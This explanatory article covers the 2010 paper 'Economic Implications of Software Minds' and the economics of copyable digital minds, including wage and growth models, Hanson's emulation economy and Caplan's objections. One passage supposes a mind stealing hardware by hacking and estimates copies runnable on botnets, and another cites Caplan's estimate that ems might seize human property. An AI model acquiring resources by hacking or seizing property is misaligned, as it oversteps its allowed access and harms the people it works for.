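# "Economic Implications of Software Minds" (2010): Cheaply Copied Minds, Wages and Growth

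## The 2010 paper and the economics it draws on

"Economic Implications of Software Minds" is an eight-page conference paper from 2010 about what would happen to an economy if people could copy minds the way they copy computer files. Steven Kaas, Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon and Peter Salamon wrote it. It came out of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

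A software mind is a digital mind that can do human work and that its owner can copy as a file. It might be an AI that engineers designed from scratch, or a brain emulation, which is a working computer model of a particular human brain, made by scanning that brain. The economist Robin Hanson had been writing about the economics of emulations since 1994, and the 2010 paper is part of the small literature that developed around that work.

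### Origin and publication

The paper began as "Software Minds and Endogenous Growth", one of several projects in the institute's 2010 Singularity Research Challenge. Others dealt with containing a superintelligent AI, collective action problems, and whether human goals are coherent. The challenge was a fundraising drive in which donors had pledged to match every contribution made before the end of February, up to $100,000. On the last day, the blogger Razib Khan, in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, passed on the institute's appeal for the final $11,840.

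Later, someone asked in an online forum what had become of all these papers. A commenter who was evidently Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with the institute, answered that many had appeared only after long delays because the planners had underestimated how hard it was to get skilled people to make progress on them. The software minds project had led to a conference paper, which was still under development and not yet a journal article. Another participant pointed out that donors had not funded that project. A further comment confirmed that only two papers had received earmarked money and that most of the donations had gone into the institute's general funds.

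The conference was ECAP 2010, the eighth European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, held in Munich from 4 to 6 October. Klaus Mainzer edited the proceedings, and Verlag Dr. Hut published them. (The dates and the editor's name come from the catalogue record of an unrelated contribution, *Software development* (2010).) MIRI's publication list places five papers in the volume, including the economics paper. Anna Salamon and Rayhawk also wrote one with János Kramár on how intelligible intelligence is. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) discusses the argument that cheap computing power would bring human-level AI before 2060.

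Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cited Mainzer's proceedings for other papers from the Munich volume, but for Kaas and colleagues he cited a Singularity Institute document dated 10 August 2010. The most likely explanation is that the institute posted its own copy two months before the conference. "Economic Implications of Software Minds" seems never to have appeared in a journal. MIRI's list notes later journal publication for several other papers but not for this one, and searches for the title turn up no journal version.

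The full text of "Economic Implications of Software Minds" was unavailable at the time of writing, so this account relies on second-hand descriptions, which give little detail. The most useful is a sentence by Sotala, who contrasted earlier work on uploads (brain emulations) with two papers, one by Hanson and this one by Kaas and colleagues, that look more generally at the "economic effects of digital minds that can be copied". Sotala's description shows that the paper covered copyable minds of any kind, designed or emulated, but not which equations the four authors used or how strong their conclusions were.

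One of the four, Salamon, set out the premise separately in a piece from January 2011. Salamon (2011) wrote that designing the first AI takes research, but making more means copying software, so the population of digital minds can expand to fill the available hardware. Salamon gave this as one of four reasons to expect a fairly rapid transition to a world with such minds. The project's original name is another clue, since it included "endogenous growth", the name of a branch of economic theory. The phrase was no longer in the title by the time of publication.

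### Marginal cost and the wage

Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of something. It can be very different from the cost of the first unit. A studio may spend $100 million making a film and a fraction of a cent sending it to one more viewer.

Human workers have a high marginal cost. Sotala cites an average of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising a child in the United States over 18 years, and adds that it usually takes two or three decades before the child can do productive work. The research needed to create the first software mind has an unknown cost, but each additional working copy costs little beyond its hardware cost, the price of renting and powering the computer that runs it for a given time.

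In standard economics, competition ties the wage to what one more worker adds, which economists call the marginal product of labor. Suppose a fifth baker would add $200 a day to a bakery's takings after the cost of ingredients, a sixth $150 and a seventh $110. If the going wage is $140 a day, the owner hires six bakers.

If the wage were only $100 while the sixth baker still added $150, a rival bakery could offer $110 and still profit, a third could offer $120, and the bidding would push the wage up. At a wage of $180, owners would let the sixth baker go, and bakers without jobs would offer to work for less, pushing the wage down. All six bakers earn about the same, including the first, who may have added far more than $140, because the owner can replace any of them at the going wage.

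This is only a tendency, because minimum wages, unions and towns with a single large employer all weaken the link between pay and what a worker adds. Still, it means that a worker's pay depends on how many similar workers there are, as well as on skill and effort. The seventh baker adds less than the sixth because the ovens are already busy.

### The production function

Economists put this into a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of capital, labor and technology used. A common textbook version, leaving technology aside for the moment, is

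Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labor. If capital and labor each earn their marginal product, each one's exponent is also its share of income. For much of the twentieth century, workers in rich countries did receive about two thirds of income.

In an example economy, 100 units of capital and 100 workers produce 100 units of output. One more worker would add about 0.67, so that is the wage. The 100 workers together earn 67, and the owners of capital get the other 33. Doubling only the capital multiplies output by the cube root of two, a rise of 26%. Doubling only the workers raises output by 59%. Doubling both doubles output, since the economy then amounts to two copies of the original.

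| Change | Output | Wage per worker | Earnings per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double capital only | +26% | +26% | −37% |
| Double labor only | +59% | −21% | +59% |
| Double both | +100% | no change | no change |

The first row shows diminishing returns. Each further doubling of capital raises output by the same 26%, so an economy with a fixed workforce needs a thousand times as much capital to produce ten times as much output. This is the usual explanation for why adding machines cannot by itself keep an economy growing quickly. Firms cannot manufacture labor, so its scarcity limits growth.

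In the second row, labor doubles and capital does not, so the economy grows but each worker earns less. Total wages rise by 59%, but twice as many workers share them. In the third row, each worker's wage holds steady because capital has kept pace with labor.

### Substitutes and complements

A machine is a substitute for a worker if it can do the work instead, and a complement if it makes the worker's labor more valuable. The same machine can be a substitute for some workers and a complement to others. Spreadsheet software took over the work of clerks who did sums by hand, but it made the accountants who interpreted those sums more productive.

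In the formula, an ordinary tool counts toward K, and more tools raise wages, as the first row of the table shows. A machine that can do everything a worker does is in effect another worker, so it counts toward L. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, makes the same point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can stand in fully for human labor. It argues that deploying AGI on a large scale would be equivalent to a massive increase in the supply of labor. That would lower the marginal product of labor, and so the wage, unless capital or technology grew enough to compensate.

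Under the formula, machine labor lowers wages only if it grows faster than the other things that workers need. Epoch AI considers this plausible because the number of AIs could rise as fast as manufacturers can make new hardware. The formula also treats all labor as interchangeable. If only humans can do some tasks, human and machine labor are no longer a single quantity, and the second row is no longer a reliable guide to what humans earn.

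### Exogenous and endogenous growth

Adding technology gives Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where A measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of capital and labor. Growth models differ mainly in what makes A rise.

In an exogenous growth model, the economist sets the growth rate of A from outside the model. If A rises by 1% a year and the workforce stays constant, output settles into growth of about 1.5% a year. The extra half point comes from the additional capital that a richer economy can afford. The doubling time, which is how long output takes to double at its current growth rate, is about 47 years. Adding workers makes the economy larger but does not change how fast A improves.

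In an endogenous growth model, the economy's own research or production experience drives the improvement. A simple version makes the growth rate of A equal to

c × R / A^b

where R is the number of researchers, c is a constant, and b says how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If b is zero, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. If b is above zero, the same research staff achieves less every year, and steady progress requires an ever larger staff. If b is below zero, each discovery makes the next one easier and growth keeps speeding up. Economists disagree about the value of b, and forecasts of very fast growth are sensitive to it.

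Endogenous growth also allows increasing returns, where doubling every input more than doubles output. If doubling capital and labor also produces enough new research to raise A by 10%, output rises by a factor of 2.2 instead of 2. Anders Sandberg (2009) reviewed models of the technological singularity, a hypothetical period of extremely rapid technological change, and concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

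For example, if an economy's growth rate rises by about 7% each time the economy doubles in size, and the first doubling takes 20 years, the second takes 18.7 and the third 17.4. The intervals keep shrinking by the same proportion, so their sum is finite, and an unlimited number of doublings fits into roughly 300 years. At a fixed growth rate, the same period would hold 15 doublings. No real economy could keep doubling without limit, so some constraint that the equation omits, such as energy or raw materials, would have to slow growth before then.

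Sandberg similarly concluded that copyable "mental capital", whether AI or brain emulations, would make extremely rapid growth likely. In the equation for A, the number of researchers R would no longer depend on how many people are born and how long it takes to train them.

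## How cheap copying would change wages and growth

This section reconstructs the strongest version of the 2010 paper's argument from writers close to its four authors and from later growth theory. The paper's own steps, formulas and figures may differ.

"Economic Implications of Software Minds" (2010) argues that copying would push wages down toward the cost of hardware for any work that software minds can do, and that it would speed up growth because firms could manufacture labor.

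### One training bill, many workers

Training a tenth surgeon costs as much as training the first, but the developer of a software mind pays for training only once, however many copies run. If training a surgeon-level mind costs $10 billion and hospitals run 1,000 copies, each copy has to earn back $10 million. With ten million copies, each has to earn back only $1,000. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments about AI and economic growth, says that developers of large AI systems can likewise spread the training cost over a vast number of running copies, which is impossible with what a human learns in a lifetime.

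Sotala treats copyability as one of several "co-operative advantages" that digital minds would have over humans. Another is skill transfer, which amounts to copying part of a mind. If skills come in separable modules, one mind can master a skill and share it with all the others, so retraining a whole workforce also becomes a one-time expense. Sotala also discusses Shulman's suggestion that an owner could save a brain emulation while it was rested and motivated, delete the running copy when it tired, and start again from the saved one. The hardware would then run a rested emulation around the clock.

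A mind or its owner could buy the hardware for more copies or steal it by hacking. The wage argument depends only on buying it, but Sotala roughly estimated how many copies could run on stolen hardware. One study he cited found that networks of hijacked computers could reach 350,000 machines, while another found that their effective size rarely exceeded a few thousand. If future machines were a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012, and one mind needed 10^13 arithmetic operations per second, a network of 350,000 machines could run about 12,000 copies.

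### How far the wage falls

Salamon set out the copying premise in *The Intelligence Explosion*, a January 2011 piece written with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to Salamon and Bostrom (2011), buyers can keep adding AIs until a new one produces less than its computation costs.

Suppose that human bookkeepers earn $50,000 a year and that a software mind can do the same work on hardware that costs $10,000 a year to rent and power. An owner who runs one more copy and offers its work for $45,000 makes a profit of $35,000. Other owners see this and run more copies too. As the number of copies grows, clients have less valuable work for each new one, and the going rate drops to $40,000, then $25,000, then $12,000. At $10,000, making another copy is no longer profitable. Sotala describes the same end point and credits the argument to Hanson.

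An owner who charged only the hardware cost would never recover the training bill, so the price must include a training fee if anyone is to train the next mind. That fee can be small. A $10 billion training bill spread over ten million copies that each work for two years adds $500 a year to the $10,000 hardware cost.

A client who can rent a copy for about $10,000 a year has no reason to pay a human bookkeeper more for identical work. The human would actually earn much less than $10,000, because people work fewer hours. A copy that never rests works 8,760 hours a year, so its hardware costs about $1.14 an hour. A person who works 1,800 hours at that rate earns roughly $2,050 a year.

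This calculation does not depend on the cost of human food and housing. If hardware cost more than human workers, nobody would run copies and human pay would stay where it was. If hardware were very cheap, pay could fall below what a person needs to survive. In 2012 the range of plausible hardware costs was very wide. Sotala cited an estimate that emulating a brain in real time would most likely take between 10^18 and 10^25 operations per second, and that a million dollars would buy such hardware between 2019 and 2044. A million-dollar computer that lasts five years costs $200,000 a year before electricity, so an emulation at that price would compete only with highly paid people. The estimates Sotala collected for designed AIs were much lower, at 10^14 operations per second or less.

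Sotala notes that copied workers would each be poor but would control a great deal of wealth as a group, and that their ability to use it would depend on how well they could co-operate. This assumes that the copies keep their earnings. If a company owned them, it would receive the income instead.

### Why the economy would grow faster

The earlier example economy has 100 units of capital, 100 workers and 100 units of output. If each year it saves 25% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out, capital rises to 120 units in the first year and output rises by about 6%. With a fixed workforce and fixed technology, each later year brings a smaller gain. Growth stops when capital reaches about 1,118 units, because replacing worn-out machines then uses all of the economy's savings. At that point, output is only 2.2 times its starting level.

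Software minds remove this ceiling, because savings can add workers as well as machines. The essay *Brain emulation economies* (2015) explains that the population of emulated workers can grow as fast as factories can make computers to run them. If machines and minds both double, output doubles, and the larger output pays for the next doubling. Growth can continue at the same rate even if technology never improves.

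*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a more formal version. In its model, production needs both physical action and instructions that direct it, and more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of the other. Machines and human muscle supply the action, while human thought and digital software supply the instructions. The amount of digital thinking depends on the level of technology, the efficiency of algorithms and the amount of computing power. Computing power is a form of capital, so an economy can accumulate more of it per person, whereas human thinking grows only with the population. As long as production needs some human thinking, that thinking is the bottleneck. Full automation removes this bottleneck, and long-run growth is then proportional to the growth of computing power and robots.

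The argument so far holds technology fixed, but copies can do research too. *Economic consequences of AGI*, a short overview, describes a feedback loop in which better machine intelligence produces more and better machine researchers, who improve it further. This also affects wages, because better chips and more efficient software lower the hardware cost of a mind. More copies are then worth running, and some of them can work on the next improvement. Salamon and Bostrom add that software researchers could think faster whenever faster hardware arrived, and that developers could edit and test new versions of them as quickly as they do other software. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which is covered in the later discussion of the evidence.

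Salamon and Bostrom also point out that growth has sped up by huge factors before. Early humans needed roughly a million years to add enough infrastructure to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and by 2011 the world economy was growing by that amount every ninety minutes. They inferred only that the present pace of innovation does not guarantee the future pace, not that AI would bring another jump of this kind.

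### A worked example

The production function introduced earlier is enough to show both effects. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from the works cited.

Let K now stand for all capital, which owners split between ordinary machines and hardware for minds. One mind needs h units of capital and does the work of one human. Human labor is too small a part of the total to matter. If a share s of capital goes into minds, there are sK/h of them, and output is

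Y = ((1 − s) × K)^(1/3) × (s × K / h)^(2/3)

Output is highest when s is two thirds. With 300 units of capital and h equal to 1, an even split gives 150 units of output, while 100 units of machines and 200 of mind hardware give 159. Going further, to 50 and 250, brings output down to 146. Nobody has to plan the best split, since owners move capital to whichever use pays more until both pay the same. At that point,

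output per unit of capital = 0.529 × h^(−2/3)

wage = 0.529 × h^(1/3)

All income in this economy goes to the owners of capital, so each unit of capital earns 0.529 × h^(−2/3) a year. The hardware for one mind is h units of capital, so it rents for h times that amount, or 0.529 × h^(1/3) a year, which equals the wage.

Now suppose better technology cuts h from 1 to 1/8. With 300 units of capital, 25% of output saved and 5% of capital wearing out each year, the results are as follows.

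| | h = 1 | h = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of minds | 200 | 1,600 |
| Output | 159 | 635 |
| Output per unit of capital | 0.529 | 2.117 |
| Wage | 0.529 | 0.265 |
| Yearly growth | 8% | 48% |
| Doubling time | about 9 years | about 21 months |

Output quadruples and the wage halves. The wage falls because eight times as many minds now share the same 100 units of machines, so each mind has a sixteenth of a unit to work with instead of half a unit. Growth rises because a quarter of a much larger output goes into new capital each year. A thousandfold fall in h would cut the wage to a tenth and multiply output per unit of capital by a hundred, so the results depend heavily on which of the widely varying hardware estimates is used.

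The growth rates are less robust than the ratios because they depend on the general level of productivity, which the example sets at 1. At a third of that level, the same fall in h would still quadruple output and halve the wage, but growth would rise from slightly below zero to about 13% a year.

Leaving out human labor simplifies the output figures and does not change the wage once owners are running some minds. In the original economy of 100 machines and 100 people, if h is 1, a mind would earn the human wage of 0.667 on hardware that earns only 0.333 as an ordinary machine. Owners therefore convert machines into minds until they have converted a third of them. There are then 33 minds working beside 100 people, output is 6% higher, and the wage has fallen by 21%, to 0.529. Human pay drops to hardware cost while people are still three quarters of the workforce. If one mind had needed more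 than two units of capital, owners would have built none and the wage would have stayed at 0.667.

The change in a person's total income depends on how much capital they own. When h falls from 1 to 1/8, the wage drops by 0.265, but each unit of capital earns 1.588 more. A worker who owns a sixth of a unit, worth about four months of the old wage, breaks even. Anyone with more capital gains, and someone who lives on wages alone loses half their income.

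*Explosive growth from AI automation* reports a similar calculation with more realistic costs. It finds that standard growth models predict a substantial acceleration once they include substitutes for human labor, even without increasing returns or endogenous technological progress. A tenfold or hundredfold fall in the cost of running the software would strengthen the result considerably. The review does not strongly endorse the calculation because the calculation relies on many simplifications, such as leaving out the cost of robots. Industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each.

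### What the argument assumes

The example treats a software mind as a perfect substitute for a human worker. Pay falls to the cost of hardware only for work that copies can do as well as people. If customers insist on a human nurse, or a task needs hands that no robot can match, the price of a copy does not directly limit what people earn for that work. The growth result depends on a stronger assumption, that software minds and machines can do everything production requires. Otherwise production still needs human labor, which saving cannot increase.

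Wages would also depend on competition among the owners of the minds. A firm that controlled the only capable mind could run fewer copies and charge more for each. In the worked example, every 1% increase in labor lowers the wage by about a third of a percent if the stock of machines stays the same, so a single owner of all the minds would earn the most by charging 50% more than hardware cost. People who did the same work could charge that higher price too, but cheaper hardware would still lower their pay.

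Finally, the supply of hardware has to keep up with demand. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper on the moral status of such minds, explicitly assumes that manufacturers can build hardware rapidly as long as the hardware's output pays for its manufacture. If chip factories or power stations cannot expand fast enough, owners of minds bid up the rental on existing computers. The wage still equals that rental, but both stay above the cost of producing more hardware, and the computers' owners keep the difference.

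If, however, the software for minds arrives long after computers become powerful enough to run it, which Sotala calls a hardware overhang, many suitable machines will already exist. Their owners could then fill them with copies, and wages could fall before manufacturers build any more chips.

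## Hanson's economics of brain emulations

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who trained as a physicist, had published most of his version of this argument before the 2010 paper. He described the incentives to copy minds in 1994. In 1998 he built a growth model and made a projection from the long history of economic growth, which he revisited in a 2008 article. His book *The Age of Em* followed in 2016.

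### Why emulations would multiply

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) starts from the possibility that designing an intelligent program is so hard that computers might match the brain's power long before anyone could write one. Engineers who understood how small units of the brain behave could still copy a whole brain into software, much as a programmer can move an old program to a new machine without knowing why it works.

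Hanson's main example is an emulated contract lawyer. A lender offers her the price of a new computer brain and body for a copy of herself. The copy would start life in debt and without possessions, but fully trained in law. If its wages would cover the loan and still leave it a life worth living, the lawyer might agree, and then agree again for further copies. Even if most emulated lawyers refuse, a few who accept are enough to push wages down, as long as they cannot collude to keep pay high, because each can supply as many lawyers as the market wants. Pay for contract law then falls to nearly the lowest wage that any of them will accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of that one person.

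How far wages fall therefore depends on the emulations' preferences as well as on the price of hardware. Copying might stop because no capable emulation thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. Otherwise it continues until wages reach subsistence, the level below which an emulation would work too badly to cover its own costs. Hanson expects copying to push wages most of the way to subsistence, since the emulations most willing to copy themselves would soon outnumber the rest and lenders would seek them out. He does not expect emulations to become as poor as possible, because selection would favor families of copies that earn the highest return on their investments. These families would keep any leisure that made them more productive and give up the rest.

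In this scenario total wealth rises, but the population grows faster, so wealth per emulation falls. Ordinary humans' ability to work loses much of its value, but they also own land, shares and loans to emulations. Hanson argued that most of them would gain overall, provided their assets were well diversified and a large part of the emulations' wages went toward repaying loans. He suggested letting people sell a fraction of their future wages in exchange for shares in mutual funds. He would rather tax emulations to compensate those who still lost than ban copies, though he admitted that political systems have often failed to find such bargains.

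### The growth model

In September 1998 Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a formal analysis that covered "uploads or AIs". The 2001 revision, by Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, uses the production function

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital (including education), and A is the general level of technology. L is labor, the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. A computer can therefore count as a tool that complements workers, in M, or as a worker, in L. Its price, P, is the same either way.

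At first P is so high that a machine worker would cost more to rent than a human earns, so nobody builds one. Ordinary computers still get cheaper and more common, which raises output, and human wages rise in step with output per person. Hanson interprets the industrial age this way.

The next step is to work out what a computer has to earn. Its owner needs the normal rate of interest, I, and also has to make up for the computer's falling price. If d is the rate at which computer prices fall, the yearly rent is

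rent = (I + d) × P

When prices halve every two years, d is about 35% a year. At 10% interest, a $1,000 computer must then earn about $450 a year.

Once P has fallen far enough for this rent to match the human wage, investors start building machine workers, and competition then keeps the wage equal to the rent. If I and d are steady, the wage falls at the same rate as P. If P halves every two years, a job that paid $40,000 would pay $20,000 after two years and $1,250 after ten. In the model, the wage can fall below what a human needs to live on.

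The long-run growth rate also changes. Writing a for the growth rate of general technology and n for that of the human population, Hanson's formulas come to

before: growth = (a + αn + γd) / (1 − β − γ)

after: growth = (a + (α + γ)d) / (1 − β − α − γ)

In the numerator, labor's contribution to production used to grow with the human population, at 1.5% a year. It now benefits from the 35% yearly fall in computer prices. In the denominator, labor is now one of the inputs that an economy can build up by saving. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5, γ at 0.02 and a at 1%. The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to slower falls in computer prices, and Hanson did not calculate those results.

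| Case | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machine workers, computer prices halve every 2 years | 45% | 18 months |
| Same, but some jobs remain for humans only (share 0.05) | 31% | 27 months |
| Machine workers, prices halve every 4 years | 25% | 34 months |
| Machine workers, prices constant | 4.3% | 16 years |

Most of the tenfold speedup comes from the falling price of computers. With constant computer prices, machine workers raise growth only from 2.9% to 4.3%. The earlier example with h gave steady growth without technical progress, but Hanson assumes that doubling every input raises output by only about 71%, so saving alone cannot sustain growth. This assumption about inputs is one of those that make his estimate conservative. When he raised the three exponents by a fifth and lowered a to keep past growth the same, the doubling time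 with machine workers fell to less than six months. Other assumptions are more generous, since capital never wears out in the model, new machines are ready for work at once, and computer prices keep halving every two years while the fast growth lasts.

The human-only jobs in the third row matter more for wages than for growth. Some customers may pay for the status of being served by a person. If such work keeps a constant share of the economy, human wages rise with total output even when machines do all the other work.

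### From tool to rival, job by job

In the simple model, computers become able to do every human job at the same moment. Hanson's next version ranks jobs by how large an advantage humans have over computers. Computers do the jobs where this advantage is below a certain level, and humans do the rest. The jobs complement one another, so a computer that takes over bookkeeping raises the value of the work that people still do.

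The human wage is then what a computer earns multiplied by the human advantage in the border job. If computer earnings halve while the border moves from jobs that people do twice as well as a computer to jobs that they do six times as well, the human wage rises by half. Wages can keep rising like this for a long time. But if the human advantage has a maximum, the border eventually approaches it, and wages then fall nearly as fast as computer prices. If there is no maximum, wages may never fall. Hanson's algebra does not settle whether a maximum exists.

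In Hanson's model, computers could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three quarters in four years. This assumes that the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile of the ranking as in the job at the 25th, that computer prices halve every two years, and that output per person grows by 22% a year. A version of the model that separates hardware, software and education from other capital gives much the same results.

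### Why Hanson kept technology exogenous

Hanson used exogenous growth "to avoid the accusation that I cooked my big growth speedup implications", as he explained in an October 1998 mailing-list exchange quoted by Bailey (1998) in *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. Endogenous models can produce a wider range of growth rates, and economists agree less about how to build them.

Hanson included one endogenous example, based on learning by doing. General technology improves with the total amount the economy has ever produced, and computers get cheaper with the total number ever built. He picked learning rates that reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time, then let machines take over a small part of human labor's role. When labor's exponent drops from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time falls to 13 months, compared with 14 years for the same change in the exogenous model. At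 0.24, steady growth is impossible, and the economy accelerates without limit.

It is hard to believe a forecast that growth will run away once machines have taken over 4% of labor's role. The threshold is also sensitive to the learning rate for computers. With an exponent of 0.85 instead of Hanson's 0.89, the threshold rises to about 8%, although that exponent no longer fits the 16-year doubling time. Both thresholds are low, which explains why Hanson regarded his exogenous figures as the cautious ones.

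### The extrapolation from past eras

Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, takes a separate approach that uses no production function. It divides the human past into eras of roughly steady growth. The hunter-gatherer population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years, doubling about every 250,000 years. Farming communities doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as farming.

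If another transition followed the same pattern, growth would speed up by a factor of between 60 and 250. Hanson put the new doubling time at between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks to three months, so his doubling times are roughly a third of what the article's figures imply. Even a doubling time of three months would be extraordinary. He estimated that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from trend.

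Two transitions are very little data, and the speedups differ by a factor of four. The timing of the next transition is even less certain. Hanson counted nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, which would make the next transition overdue. He got a date of about 2075 when he used the growth of animal brains, with its 16 doublings, as the comparison. In the growth paper, he had cited his 1998 projection from historical trends, which gave a median date of about 2025 for a move to a doubling time of one or two years. That date has passed without such a jump.

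History alone cannot show what would cause the next transition. Hanson reasoned that improving a single industry could not cause it, because farming, mining, energy and transport are each a small part of a rich economy. Labor receives about two thirds of income, so a replacement for human labor is the natural candidate. He gave three reasons why machine workers would speed up growth: factories can make them faster than people can raise and educate children, their cost falls as fast as the cost of computing, and a larger computer industry would improve computers faster.

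### Humans in *The Age of Em*

*The Age of Em* uses a doubling time of one month, which would multiply output by about 4,000 in a year, compared with growth of 57% in the exogenous growth model. Hanson based the monthly figure on the pattern of past eras and on an estimate of how fast factories could reproduce themselves. According to passages quoted in a 2016 Econlib review by Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, some 3D printers could already make half of their own parts in about three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in five weeks.

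The book's emulations, or ems, earn near-subsistence wages, which roughly cover the computer hardware, energy, cooling and communication they need. Hanson notes that such wages were normal for almost all humans until a few hundred years ago. He also argues that poor ems need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain, and could have good entertainment and a comfortable retirement.

Biological humans can no longer earn a living by working. They live far from the em cities, and most retire comfortably on their investments in the em economy. As a group they start out owning everything the em economy grows from, including real estate, stocks, bonds and patents. If the economy doubled every 18 months, savings that kept pace with it would grow a thousandfold in 15 years. Someone with no savings would get nothing from this growth without help from others, which is why Hanson had been urging people since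 1994 to diversify their assets and save more.

### Hanson and the 2010 paper

Hanson's 1994 essay and *The Age of Em* are about emulations, while Kaas and colleagues wrote about software minds of any kind. Hanson's growth model, however, also applies to designed AIs. The work by Hanson that Sotala grouped with the 2010 paper was most likely a version of that model. Hanson concentrated on emulations elsewhere because he thought copying the brain was the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century, as he explained in IEEE Spectrum.

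The choice between emulations and designed AI affects the wage argument. An emulation has a human's preferences, so someone has to persuade it to work for low pay, force it to, or select emulations that are willing. A designed AI might have no such preferences, in which case only the cost of hardware would limit how low its price could fall.

The evidence for a contrast on growth is weaker. The 2010 paper's working title suggests that its authors meant to develop the endogenous case, which Hanson had treated as a side example, but no available description confirms which kind of model they used. Hanson had also moved toward the endogenous case by 2008, when he listed faster innovation among his three reasons for faster growth.

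Hanson's book is more detailed than the eight-page 2010 paper and covers the cities, organizations and social life of ems. One of his main results, which he summarized in *Brain emulation economies*, is that em cities would be larger than ours because commuting would not congest them. In a second Econlib post (2016), Caplan ranked the book at or above the 99th percentile of work by tenured social scientists for its number of forecasts.

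In both works, copying drives wages toward the cost of running a mind and lets the workforce grow as fast as hardware. Hanson (2000) wrote in a mailing list reply, *Re: No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, that the cost of labor would fall to roughly that of hardware plus energy once enough competitors had entered the market. Salamon used essentially the same lower limit for wages in 2011.

### Caplan's objections

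Caplan, in his Econlib review, accepted emulation as a premise but disputed Hanson's conclusions. He argued that employers would copy the most robot-like people available, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and would treat them as slaves. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* (2016) that most people in history have not been slaves, and that threats of pain seem to motivate only the most routine physical work. He thought the few hundred most productive people alive were a better guide, and nobody motivates them with torture. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some statements in Hanson's summary of the research on slavery were wrong and others disputable.

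The dispute hardly matters for human wages, because a person competes with the cost of running an em whether the em is free or owned. It does affect who receives the income. Caplan holds that ems would own nothing and humans would keep all the wealth, whereas Hanson expects the human share of income to fall slowly. The dispute also affects much of the book's social detail. Caplan checked claims on five randomly chosen pages and judged about 80% of them wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 12 disagreements among 19 usable claims and traced half of them to the assumption that ems are robot-like.

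Caplan also questioned whether the humans' retirement would last. Ems run so fast that they would live through millennia in one human year. If each em generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he calculated, the chance over a human year, or about a hundred em generations, would be about 40%. Caplan did not fear this outcome himself, since he expected docile ems, but he thought Hanson's picture implied it. Hanson answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would follow the em era, which he expected to last a year or two. This is a large concession, because humans' investment income depends entirely on ems continuing to respect their property rights.

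Caplan most sharply criticized the monthly doubling time, which he called Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning rules, other regulations, scarce natural resources and any crucial task that ems did badly could each hold growth back. He wrote that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and to industry, and that people eventually overcame the obstacles to both. He added that a city or nation that removed the remaining obstacles first might quickly dominate the world, which would give it a strong motive to try.

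The past jumps in growth show that Caplan's near-zero starting probability is too low for some kind of large acceleration. They are much weaker evidence for a doubling time of one month, because even if a factory could copy itself in five weeks, the supply of land, power and raw materials would have to grow as fast. Hanson's own model gives a doubling time of 18 months under its main assumptions, and even that depends on computer prices continuing to halve every two years.

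## Where the predictions could fail, and the evidence so far

### Whether wages fall to hardware cost

The wage argument depends on how well a software mind can substitute for a person. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily firms switch between labor and capital when their relative prices change. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025) reviews the theory and works out what different elasticities would mean for pay.

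The elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is currently no higher than about one, so scarce labor limits output and more machines raise wages. If AI raised the elasticity above one without making people and machines perfect substitutes, machines could drive growth on their own and labor's share of income would fall toward zero. Wages would still rise quickly, because the vast amount of capital would make each worker a little more productive. Only with perfect substitutes would more capital stop raising workers' productivity. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as natives leave wages unchanged once capital has caught up, while those with different skills raise natives' total earnings, though some natives lose.

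In the earlier worked example, the wage fell because owners moved capital from the machines people work with into hardware for minds. Trammell and Korinek call this kind of progress labor-depleting. In the version of their model closest to that example, if capital's exponent is one third, wages rise only if general technology improves more than a third as fast as robots do. If robot productivity doubled every two years, general technology would have to improve by almost 12% a year to keep wages level. In rich countries, it has improved by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

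As in Hanson's job-by-job model, wages can rise while machines take over most of the work. Suppose a product needs ten tasks in equal amounts, and 100 workers are spread evenly over them. Once machines do nine of the tasks, all 100 workers can do the tenth. With enough machines, output is then ten times as high, and each worker's labor is worth far more. If engineers later build a machine for the tenth task, pay can drop to what that machine costs to run.

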